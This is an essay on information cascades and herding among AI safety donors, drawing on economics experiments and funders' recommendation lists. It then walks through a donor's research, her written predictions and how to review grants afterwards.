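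In Banerjee's example, 100 diners choose between two restaurants, one with a very slightly better reputation. Ninety-nine have private evidence that the other restaurant is better, but the remaining diner, whose evidence favors the one with the better reputation, chooses first and picks it. The second diner's evidence cancels out the first diner's, so the second diner follows reputation, and everyone else does the same for the same reason. All 100 eat at what is almost certainly the worse restaurant. A famous founder could give a charity the same small advantage.

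Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. Suppose someone publishes an evaluation that favours Birch and is as reliable as one donor's private research. Alder's lead falls from two pieces of evidence to one. The next donor whose own research favours Birch then has equal evidence for both and gives to Birch, and later donors can again learn from gifts. So even a rough public evaluation of AI safety groups could be useful.

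Unlike the restaurants in Banerjee's model, charities run out of room for more funding. Once a small charity has covered its budget, the next donor should give elsewhere, even if earlier donors were right about it. Donors also differ from Banerjee's diners in that they see who gave but rarely see who considered giving and decided not to.

### What can look like a cascade

People sometimes agree because they have each found good evidence. Michael Dickens and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2025, but the fund's recommendation that year can't explain Dickens's opinion, because he had already ranked MIRI second among his options in 2015 and made it a finalist again in 2024. He gives MIRI extra credit for that history because he expects to keep liking a group he has liked for so long.

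Some evaluators agree because they rely on the same source. Zvi, a recommender for the fund, wrote in 2025 that a fellow recommender with a background in standards was impressed by the AI Standards Lab. A donor who counts both the fund's grant to the lab and Zvi's praise may be counting one recommender's opinion twice. Zvi also wrote that fellow recommenders thought highly of the judgment of Thomas Larsen, who led the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Nobody here has ignored their own information, so this isn't a cascade, but the donor still has less evidence than it seems.

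People may also act together deliberately. A matching pledge rewards donors for giving where someone else has promised to give. *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, asked readers to sign up for a march on Washington that MIRI would hold only if 100,000 people signed. The number of signatures matters to someone deciding whether to join, but it isn't evidence that marches work.

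A donor can often tell these cases apart by asking a supporter what they would have chosen without knowing what anyone else had done. Someone in a cascade would have to admit that they might have chosen differently.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt tested the model with students in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One container held two balls marked A and one marked B, and the other held the reverse. They picked a container at random, and each student privately saw one ball drawn from it, a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. The students then guessed the container aloud, one after another, and earned $2 for a correct guess. Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong container.

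Cascades look less permanent in longer experiments. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) ran sequences of 20 or 40 people. Cascades kept collapsing and forming again because some people trusted their own evidence when, under the model, they should have copied others. When a cascade collapsed and the group settled on the other answer, the switch was more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

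*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combines data from 13 such experiments. When people would have done better, on average, to ignore their own evidence and follow others, they earned only 53% of what they could have, compared with 50% for random guessing. They would have earned more by copying others more often, but relying on their own evidence gave later participants more information.

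These results don't show that AI safety donors copy each other too little. The students knew that everyone else had seen a ball just as informative as theirs. A donor doesn't know how much evidence another donor had, and may assume that a large funder investigated a group when it actually relied on a friend's advice. The students also learned the right answer at the end of each round, whereas AI safety donors may never learn whether they chose well, so a mistaken cascade could last much longer.

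### Lead donors and online lenders

Fundraisers have long believed that a large early gift attracts smaller ones. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested this in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* by writing to 3,000 households in Florida, asking for money to buy computers for a university research centre. The letters said that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the money it needed. Households told that it had 67% gave nearly six times as much in total as those told that it had 10%. Some letters also promised a refund if the campaign missed its target, which raised donations by about 20%.

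The seed money may have worked without giving donors any evidence that the centre was good. A donor who hears that a campaign is two-thirds funded has more reason to expect it to succeed, so their gift is less likely to be wasted. This is closer to coordination than to a cascade, and the same reasoning applies to an AI safety group that needs a minimum amount to keep operating.

In *How can Bill and Melinda Gates increase other people's donations to fund public goods?*, Karlan and List (2020) tested whether a lead donor's reputation affects how much other people give. An anti-poverty charity raised more money when it named the Gates Foundation as the matching donor than when it left the donor anonymous. The match was equally generous in both cases, so the extra money probably came from people who took the foundation's support as a sign of quality. AI safety donors may treat a grant from Coefficient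 Giving or Jaan Tallinn the same way.

Small early gifts can matter too, even when they carry no information. In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) picked 200 new projects with no backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and gave money to a random half. About seven in ten of the funded projects attracted other backers, compared with about four in ten of the rest. Larger gifts from the researchers did not help much more than small ones.

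This is encouraging for someone with $500 to give to an unknown researcher on Manifund, because the gift might attract other donors. But those donors may be wrong to take the first gift as a sign that the project is good. The researchers in the study chose which projects to support at random, so their support was no evidence of quality.

Following a crowd can still be sensible. Zhang and Liu (2012), in *Rational Herding in Microloan Markets*, tracked loan requests on Prosper.com, a US site where many individuals each fund part of a loan. Requests that already had a lot of funding attracted more, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between requests. This effect was stronger for borrowers with obvious weaknesses, such as poor credit grades, and weaker for borrowers with endorsements from friends. Lenders seem to have reasoned that people funding a borrower with bad credit must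 know something good about that borrower. Lenders who reasoned like this predicted repayment better than simple imitation would have.

An AI safety donor can reason similarly. If several people have funded a researcher with no famous employer or polished website, they probably had a specific reason, whereas ten gifts to a well-known group may reflect little more than its fame. But the lenders on Prosper.com had their own money at stake and could see within a few years whether borrowers repaid, so they had much stronger reasons than donors do to correct a mistake.

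### Looking for herding in AI safety

Nobody appears to have published a direct study of herding among AI safety donors. The next best evidence is overlap in the groups that different sources recommend or fund. The table compares four posts with the published list of recipients from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round.

| Post | Groups compared | Also on the fund's 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
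| Zvi, 2025: section on AI policy | 14 entries | 12 |
| Zvi, 2025: section on technical alignment research | 10 entries | 4 |
| Dickens, 2025: groups working on AI risk | 9 | 3 (MIRI, Palisade Research, Encode) |
| Coefficient Giving staff, 2025: AI safety | 1 | 1 (METR) |
| Astral Codex Ten, September 2026: groups for the general reader | 4 | 1 (MIRI) |

If AI safety recommenders are herding, they are doing so only loosely. No group appears in all four posts. MIRI comes closest, appearing in three posts and on the fund's list. That list doesn't include Dickens's favourite, PauseAI US, or two other groups he was considering, ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

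The largest overlap exists because Zvi's list grew out of his work as one of the fund's recommenders. The overlap is much smaller for technical research, which he chose not to investigate deeply for the fund in 2024. His policy section and the fund's list therefore draw partly on the same research.

A large overlap between two reviewers' recommendations doesn't prove that one copied the other. Suppose 50 of 100 groups are good, and two reviewers working independently each recommend 80% of the good groups and 20% of the others. The first recommends 50 groups, 40 of them good. The second would recommend 32 of those 40 and 2 of the other 10, so 68% of the first reviewer's choices would also appear on the second's list.

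Reviewers also have few groups to choose from in some areas. *The Flood*, Leicht's 2026 essay about new AI money in US politics, lists only a handful of AI safety advocacy organizations in Washington. Two people who separately decide to fund advocacy there will probably choose some of the same groups. Leicht worries that newly rich donors will give these groups more money than they can use well, which could provoke a political backlash. This could happen even if every donor decided independently.

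Individual decisions are more informative than the overlap. Dickens emailed Palisade Research in 2025 to ask about its finances and got no reply. The fund's page of further opportunities listed Palisade, so he inferred that the fund thought Palisade could use more money. He was clearly learning from someone else's choice, but he already thought well of Palisade's work and used the listing only to judge its need for money.

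Some groups also wait for the fund before approaching anyone else. In a comment on Dickens's 2024 post, someone from a group that had received only an early speculation grant said they were waiting for the fund's feedback before actively raising money elsewhere. The commenter said the lack of a full grant should lower readers' opinion of the group's work but raise their estimate of what one more donation would achieve. Both adjustments are reasonable, and a donor who makes only the first will tend to copy the fund. Another reader said the post would give them points to raise with "the-people-I-defer-to".

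The GiveWiki came closest to letting past donations directly attract new ones. *Regrant up to USD600,000 to AI Safety Projects with GiveWiki* encouraged people to register their earlier donations, because the resulting ranking might redirect part, probably less than 10%, of the $614,401 that about 50 other donors planned to give. A project could therefore gain money from an old donation without anyone evaluating the project again. The GiveWiki partly guarded against this by giving extra weight to donors with good track records. *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* also asked for more "project scouts" with different opinions, because the GiveWiki's public data favoured well-known organizations.

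Other evidence points away from herding. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, recommenders rated groups after speculation grants had been awarded. In seven cases, they recommended less than the group had already been awarded, by a total of about $590,000. Roughly a third of the nearly 90 recommendations got all their money from only one of the three tracks. This is partly because the fund's formula puts less value on a group once others have funded it, but strong herding would have produced more agreement.

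Donors might also herd by ignoring the same groups. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups are badly underfunded and that few people realize this. If so, each funder may have taken the others' lack of interest as a sign that protests don't work. But some people stay away for their own reasons. For example, one commenter on Dickens's 2024 post thought PauseAI US was probably doing more harm than good. Dickens chose the group in 2025 partly because no grantmaker supported it. That makes sense if the grantmakers were copying one another, but it is riskier if each had investigated the group and declined.

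The fund already has data that could help settle the question. Recommenders may publish their initial ratings as well as their final ones. If all twelve did, anyone could measure how far their ratings converged after discussion. Convergence alone wouldn't prove herding, because a good argument can change several people's minds. A donation platform could run a better test by hiding the amount already raised from a random half of its visitors and comparing where the two halves gave.

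### Remedies and what they cost

A donor can form an opinion before reading anyone else's. For a $2,000 gift, this might mean reading a group's own plans for half an hour, then writing down a provisional choice, a rough level of confidence and the main reason. The donor can then read the recommendation lists, see what changes, and later use the note to check whether they had a reason of their own. Besides taking time, this can make the donor too attached to the first choice, because people tend to defend what they have written, and the laboratory results suggest that they already give their own evidence too much weight. A donor who knows little about the subject should record low confidence and be ready to abandon the choice.

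People who recommend groups can publish their reasons as well as their choices. In the example of Alder and Birch, publishing the private evidence would prevent a harmful cascade. The tenth donor could read nine findings instead of counting nine gifts, and the chance of a mistake would keep falling as more people contributed. Full explanations take time, and some of the best evidence is confidential, but even a single sentence would help. The next donor could count "I visited the team and read two of its papers" as evidence and ignore "I gave because the Survival and Flourishing Fund did."

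Zvi advises donors to use their local knowledge, partly to avoid information cascades. He adds that a gift based on local knowledge provides social proof, which reassures people who can't judge the project themselves. Those are good reasons to fund an obscure project, but social proof can start another cascade if the donor never explains what they knew.

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one positive vote as soon as the comments appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote for those comments, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. One false negative vote had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected it. If AI safety forums work the same way, early praise will distort a project's reputation more than early criticism. Platforms can limit this effect by collecting ratings before reviewers see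 one another's.

Blind rating takes time and can keep reviewers from sharing useful knowledge. A reviewer who knows that an applicant faked a result should tell the others before they recommend a grant. It is better to collect initial ratings privately, then reveal them and let reviewers discuss and revise them. Even in grantmaking.ai's 15-day first round, a private first stage would have added little delay if each reviewer had submitted scores before seeing anyone else's.

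Funders can also give people credit for disagreeing. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the container experiment but paid some participants according to whether the majority of their group was right. This gave those participants a reason to reveal what they had seen instead of copying others, and fewer cascades formed. Rewarding people for agreeing with the majority increased copying. An AI safety funder that rehires only the evaluators who agree with its staff creates a similar incentive to conform.

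The Survival and Flourishing Fund records public dissent only with an asterisk, such as the one beside a $30,000 recommendation for Zig Zag Technology in 2025. Donors can see from it that someone disagreed, but not who or why, so it is hard to act on. A sentence of explanation would make it much more useful.

Rewarding dissent can also lead people to attack a good, popular group just to look independent. A critic who is usually wrong is no more useful than a supporter who copies others. Funders can reduce this problem by rewarding specific claims that turn out to be correct, such as a prediction that a group will miss its hiring target. Few outcomes in AI safety become clear quickly, so funders will mostly be rewarding claims about management and finances, not about whether the work reduced any risk.

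### When to follow someone else

A donor who joins a cascade is usually more likely to choose well than one who decides alone. In the example, donors who rely on their own research are wrong 30% of the time, compared with about 16% for those who join an established cascade. Copying mostly harms later donors, who learn nothing from the copied gift.

The case for following another donor is stronger when that donor is much better informed. Suppose the first donor to choose between Alder and Birch is an expert who is right 90% of the time. Everyone else should copy the expert, even if their own evidence disagrees, and the whole group will then be wrong 10% of the time. This is about as accurate as a majority vote among nine ordinary donors, but only one person has to do the research. Zvi similarly tells people who are giving a small amount by their own standards to do only as much checking as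 is worth their time.

The donor still has to choose the right expert, someone who has studied the group directly, shares the donor's goals, and knows whether the group still needs money. Dickens, who does his own research, trusts the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than other grantmakers, but the fund doesn't make recommendations for individual donors. Most people with less time than Dickens would do better to accept an imperfect adviser than to research groups from scratch.

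A donor can also follow an expert without hiding contrary evidence. Suppose a donor sees a cascade towards Alder but has found evidence that favours Birch. Giving to Birch would be the wrong choice 70% of the time. The donor can make the better bet by giving to Alder, and publish the evidence for Birch so that the next person has a reason to look again.

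## A worked donation and its later review

Suppose a software engineer called Ruth has $10,000 to give to AI safety in December 2026 and ten hours to decide where. She values an hour at $50, so the research costs her $500 and has to make the gift about 5% better to be worth doing. Ruth, the groups she considers and the figures about them are invented.

### Ten hours of research

Ruth picks three candidates. The first is a pooled fund that supports new projects. A friend praised the second, a research group that builds tests for deceptive AI models. She found the third, a small advocacy group working on an AI bill in her state legislature, on a year-old recommendation list. She thinks research and new laws could both lower the risk, and has no strong view on which matters more.

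| Hours | What Ruth does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes down her assumptions and a provisional ranking | Research group first, fund second, advocacy group third |
| 1.5 | Reads 20 of the fund's grant write-ups and emails its manager | The fund has two months of grants in reserve, and the manager describes three projects it would support with more money |
| 2 | Reads the research group's plan and latest paper, then emails its director | The paper looks careful, but the group has just received a large grant |
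| 2.5 | Reads the advocacy group's budget, talks to its director and phones a legislative aide | The group's main claim is true, and it lacks $4,000 for a lawyer |
| 1 | Asks everyone who advised her about conflicts of interest | Her friend used to work for the research group |
| 1 | Looks for another research group | She can't judge the proposals |
| 1 | Decides, pays and writes a record | $6,000 to the fund, $4,000 to the advocacy group |

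The research group's director replies to Ruth's email that a November grant of $900,000 will cover the group's spending for 20 months, so another $10,000 would go into its reserves. Ruth moves the group from first place to last, although she has learned nothing bad about its work. Her friend had left before the grant and didn't know about it. If Ruth had sent the email on the first day, she could have saved most of the two hours she spent on the group.

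The advocacy group claims that it rewrote a clause in last year's bill requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Ruth finds a committee aide through the legislature's website, so that the group doesn't choose whom she asks. The aide confirms that the committee used the group's wording but says the group's first draft was sloppy. The bill failed, and its sponsor will reintroduce it in January. The group can pay its four staff until May but has no money for a lawyer to check its amendments. Twenty hours of a lawyer's time would cost $4,000, and the aide's complaint is a good reason to think the group needs a lawyer.

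### When to stop and delegate

Ruth still wants to support technical work, so she looks for another research group on a public platform. She finds two proposals for detecting sabotage by AI models, but after an hour she can't tell whether either experiment would detect anything. Finding out would take perhaps ten more hours and a specialist's help. Those hours would cost her another $500, or about 8% of the $6,000 she hasn't yet allocated, and she has no reason to think her choice would be better than the fund's by that much. She should let the fund's manager choose the technical projects.

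Small donors usually have little reason to split a gift. In *Yujing's Quick takes*, Yujing looked back on about $150,000 of donations and considered it a mistake to have split money between groups in the same field. A small gift rarely covers everything a group needs, so if the first dollar does the most good at one group, the last dollar probably does too. Ruth's gift is an exception because $4,000 covers the whole cost of the lawyer. Anything more would go towards summer salaries, which the director expects regular donors to pay. The fund is unlikely to pay for the lawyer because its host charity limits spending on lobbying.

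Ruth can't prove that the lawyer is a better use of $4,000 than the fund. She has checked that the group influenced the bill and that it needs the money, but she is guessing that a state reporting law would reduce the risk. Someone who doubted that could reasonably give the whole $10,000 to the fund.

### A one-page record

Ruth writes the record on the day she gives, because it will be hard to remember what she expected once she knows how things turned out.

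| Entry | What Ruth writes |
|---|---|
| Gift | 18 December 2026: $6,000 to the fund, $4,000 to the advocacy group |
| Claim I relied on | The group rewrote the reporting clause and can't pay for a lawyer |
| Source | Committee aide, by phone, 11 December; the group's budget |
| Known conflicts | The aide knows the group's director socially; the fund's manager was raising money when we spoke |
| What would count as failure | The group hasn't hired the lawyer by 1 March 2027, or would have hired one without my gift |
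| Prediction 1 | The group will employ at least three people full-time on 31 December 2027: 70% |
| Prediction 2 | The committee will approve a bill with the reporting clause by 30 June 2027: 25% |
| Prediction 3 | The fund will publish its reasons for at least ten of its 2027 grants by 31 December 2027: 80% |

Rice keeps a simpler public record in *Donation history*. Rice describes a $500 gift to MIRI in 2018 as mostly thanks for past work, and notes doubts about MIRI's new policy of keeping research private by default and about how much more money it could use. Anyone can check those doubts later, but the entry contains no prediction to score.

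### Scoring the predictions

The Brier score is a common way to score a prediction. The donor counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts that number from the probability, and squares the result. Ruth gave a 70% chance that the advocacy group would keep at least three full-time staff. She scores (0.7 – 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 – 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

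Ruth can learn almost nothing from one score, and only a little from ten. If she gave a 70% chance to each of ten events that were really coin flips, there would be about a 17% chance that at least seven happened, which would make her look like a good forecaster. At three predictions a year, she would need more than three years to collect ten scores.

Large funders can learn more because they make many more predictions. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began recording numerical forecasts about its grants in early 2016 and published a review of their accuracy in June 2022, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. GiveWell was slightly too optimistic about events it considered likely and slightly too pessimistic about those it considered unlikely. For example, events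 it had given a 10% to 20% chance happened 25% of the time. GiveWell and the groups it funds also tended to expect things to happen sooner than they did.

GiveWell couldn't resolve some of its forecasts when they fell due. In January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would estimate a water-treatment programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers. When the date came, it didn't have enough new data to update the estimate. A small donor should predict things that someone can look up on the due date, such as staff numbers or a committee vote.

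A prediction's wording also affects its score. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2026) graded predictions he made in 2024 about his household's finances. One was a 10% chance that AI, war or another major event would make everything "weird in hard to predict ways". Two years later, he found the world appreciably different, but not in ways that greatly affected his family's spending. The forecast scores 0.01 if that outcome counts as not weird and 0.81 if it counts as weird.

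A precise prediction can still miss what the donor cares about. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* contains predictions made in 2026 about 18 proposals, including one from Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI systems. Transluce's proposal would count as a success only if two organizations publicly named its tools in official evaluations. FutureSearch noted that many AI companies and government institutes already used the tools privately, so Transluce could do what its donors hoped and still fail this test.

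FutureSearch also estimated each proposal's chances with different amounts of money, including none, and donors should copy this. Ruth might think the group has a 90% chance of hiring the lawyer with her gift and a 30% chance without it. Her gift then buys a 60-point increase, and she can later ask the director whether anyone else had offered to pay. FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* warns that its AI forecaster didn't contact the applicants and that its explanations can contain errors. It recommends further checks before giving. (FutureSearch makes the forecaster, so it has an interest in donors using such forecasts.)

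### Grading old grants

Few people have gone back to grade a whole set of AI safety grants. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds at least two years after the money went out. Sempere searched briefly online for each recipient and mostly didn't contact anyone. He excluded five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and graded the other 23.

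| Grade | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The largest share of the money, 36%, went to projects that Sempere could hardly assess. At first he was inclined to count these as failures, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. In the table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. If all six unknown projects had also done well, the figure would be 74%. Sempere described the success rate as 30% to 40%.

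Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. One was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for videos about AI alignment. Average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere graded the grant as more successful than expected. He acknowledged that he couldn't measure whether the videos led to new researchers, donors or wider social change, which was what mattered. The other assessment was of a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow, which he graded as successful as expected, relying largely on the organizer's account.

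People who already had experience in the work they applied to do seemed to have done much better than others. A donor can use this finding when choosing between applicants, though it comes from very few grants, and using it favours people who could afford to work unpaid first.

Sempere was partly disappointed by the success rate, but he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The rate alone can't show whether it was, because a fund with poor judgment would also have many failures. Sempere was less certain of his conclusions because he lacked inside information, and commenters pointed out that the fund had changed considerably between 2018 and 2021. His review is now useful mainly as an example for other reviewers, who could improve on it by writing to every recipient.

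### Donors who reviewed their own gifts

In 2024, Michael Dickens made his first direct donations to reduce existential risk, mainly to PauseAI US. He had written in a comment on Manifund that PauseAI was the only group doing public advocacy and that it was too early to say whether it was doing a good job. Reviewing the gift a year later, he counted the lack of visible results from the group's protests as weak evidence against them. But he had become more confident in protests overall, because he had since studied the research on them and found better evidence than he expected, at least for nationwide protests. He also realized that he had overlooked the group's letter-writing campaigns, which might be its most important work.

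He had also given $10,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund for a project testing which messages about AI risk people find persuasive. In 2025 he still liked that project but was less sure about the fund's next one, so he didn't give again.

Dickens's review is honest and specific, but most of it can't be scored. He wrote that the launch of MIRI's 2025 book went better than he would have predicted, perhaps in the 75th percentile, but he appears to have chosen that figure after the launch. In *Thoughts on My Donation Process*, Dickens (2025) was 75% confident that large funders' private information about some groups he disliked wouldn't materially change his mind. Nobody can check that unless a funder shows him the information.

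Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had sold some of his OpenAI equity, reviewed about $460,000 of grants in *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025). If he were choosing again, he would give Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, perhaps $50,000 instead of $100,000, and would not fund a public debate that received about $25,000. These changes amount to about 16% of the total. He made both grants because he thought the AI safety community as a whole should fund such things, but he now prefers to back people whose research he knows well and is unusually excited about. He revised his reasoning within the year and didn't need to wait for final results to do so.

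### Why success doesn't prove good judgment

Dickens thinks most of the value of protests comes from a small chance that they will grow very large. If so, a year without a breakthrough is little evidence of whether a protest group is well run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that a group is well run. A well-run group has a 10% chance of a breakthrough in any year, and a badly run one has a 2% chance. A year without a breakthrough lowers the chance that the group is well run from 30% to 28%. A breakthrough raises it to 68%, which still leaves almost a one-in-three chance that the group was badly run and lucky.

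Luck is even harder to rule out when people look only at the winners. Manifund's public index lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, an average of about 15 each. If all 22 were equally skilled and every grant had a 2% chance of great success, about six regrantors would have at least one great success, and there would be a 55% chance that somebody had two or more. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) sensibly recommends increasing the budgets of regrantors who make good grants, but a platform that judged them only by their biggest successes could reward luck. The index also lists their less famous grants, so a donor can read the reasons for those and find out what happened.

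A long run of successes is harder to put down to luck. In the same example, the chance that any of the 22 would have four great successes is about 1 in 250. Ngo used to suspect that people who kept succeeding were lucky and now believes that some are simply very good. But in AI safety, donors can only count intermediate successes. Timaeus, a research group that received an early grant through Manifund, has since merged into a nonprofit that plans to employ 40 to 80 people. The regrantor found a group that others later wanted to fund, but nobody knows yet whether its research will make AI safer.

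Bad results don't prove bad judgment either. Dickens believes MIRI's warnings about AI helped motivate Sam Altman to start OpenAI, and that OpenAI greatly increased the risk. He doesn't hold this against MIRI, because he thinks nobody could have predicted it. That reasoning is fair, but it is easy to call a harm unpredictable afterwards. A donor who writes down the main objection to a gift when making it can later check whether someone had warned of the problem.

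When Ruth reviews her gift in December 2027, she should therefore put most weight on the parts of the decision she could control. She can ask whether the group hired the lawyer, whether it would have done so anyway, and whether the aide's account was accurate. If the bill passed, 20 hours of legal work probably wasn't the reason. If it failed, the gift may still have been a good bet, since she had given the bill only a 25% chance of getting through the committee.

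### Telling advisers what happened

Advisers also need to know what came of their advice, and donors rarely tell them. Larks, who wrote the annual research reviews that ended in 2021, described this in the thread that Eevee started in 2023. The reviews had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work", and he was never sure how many people they helped. They got plenty of votes on the forum, but so did posts that took much less effort. Some donors told him they had used the reviews, sometimes years later and generally without saying how much difference it had made. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, but Larks only heard about it long afterwards and didn't know of anything Suleyman had done as a result.

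Even an adviser who knows where the money went may not know whether the advice helped. In *abrahamrowe's Quick takes*, Rowe estimated that he had recommended or commented on about $5 million of grants and had probably changed how people used about $500,000. He thought the changes had mostly cancelled out, so he couldn't tell what they had achieved.

Ruth can send the recommendation list's author a short note, which might say that she gave $4,000 to the advocacy group, that she would otherwise have given all $10,000 to a fund, and that the list's entry for the research group was out of date. The author would learn how much money the list redirected, where it would otherwise have gone, and which entry to correct. A year later, Ruth can add whether the advocacy group hired the lawyer. Donors who read the list and ignored it should write too, because an author who hears only from people who followed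 the advice will overestimate its influence.

Such notes could also help an adviser get paid. After Larks had stopped writing reviews, Austin Chen offered in the same thread to consider paying him for his past ones and commissioning new ones for 2022 and 2023.
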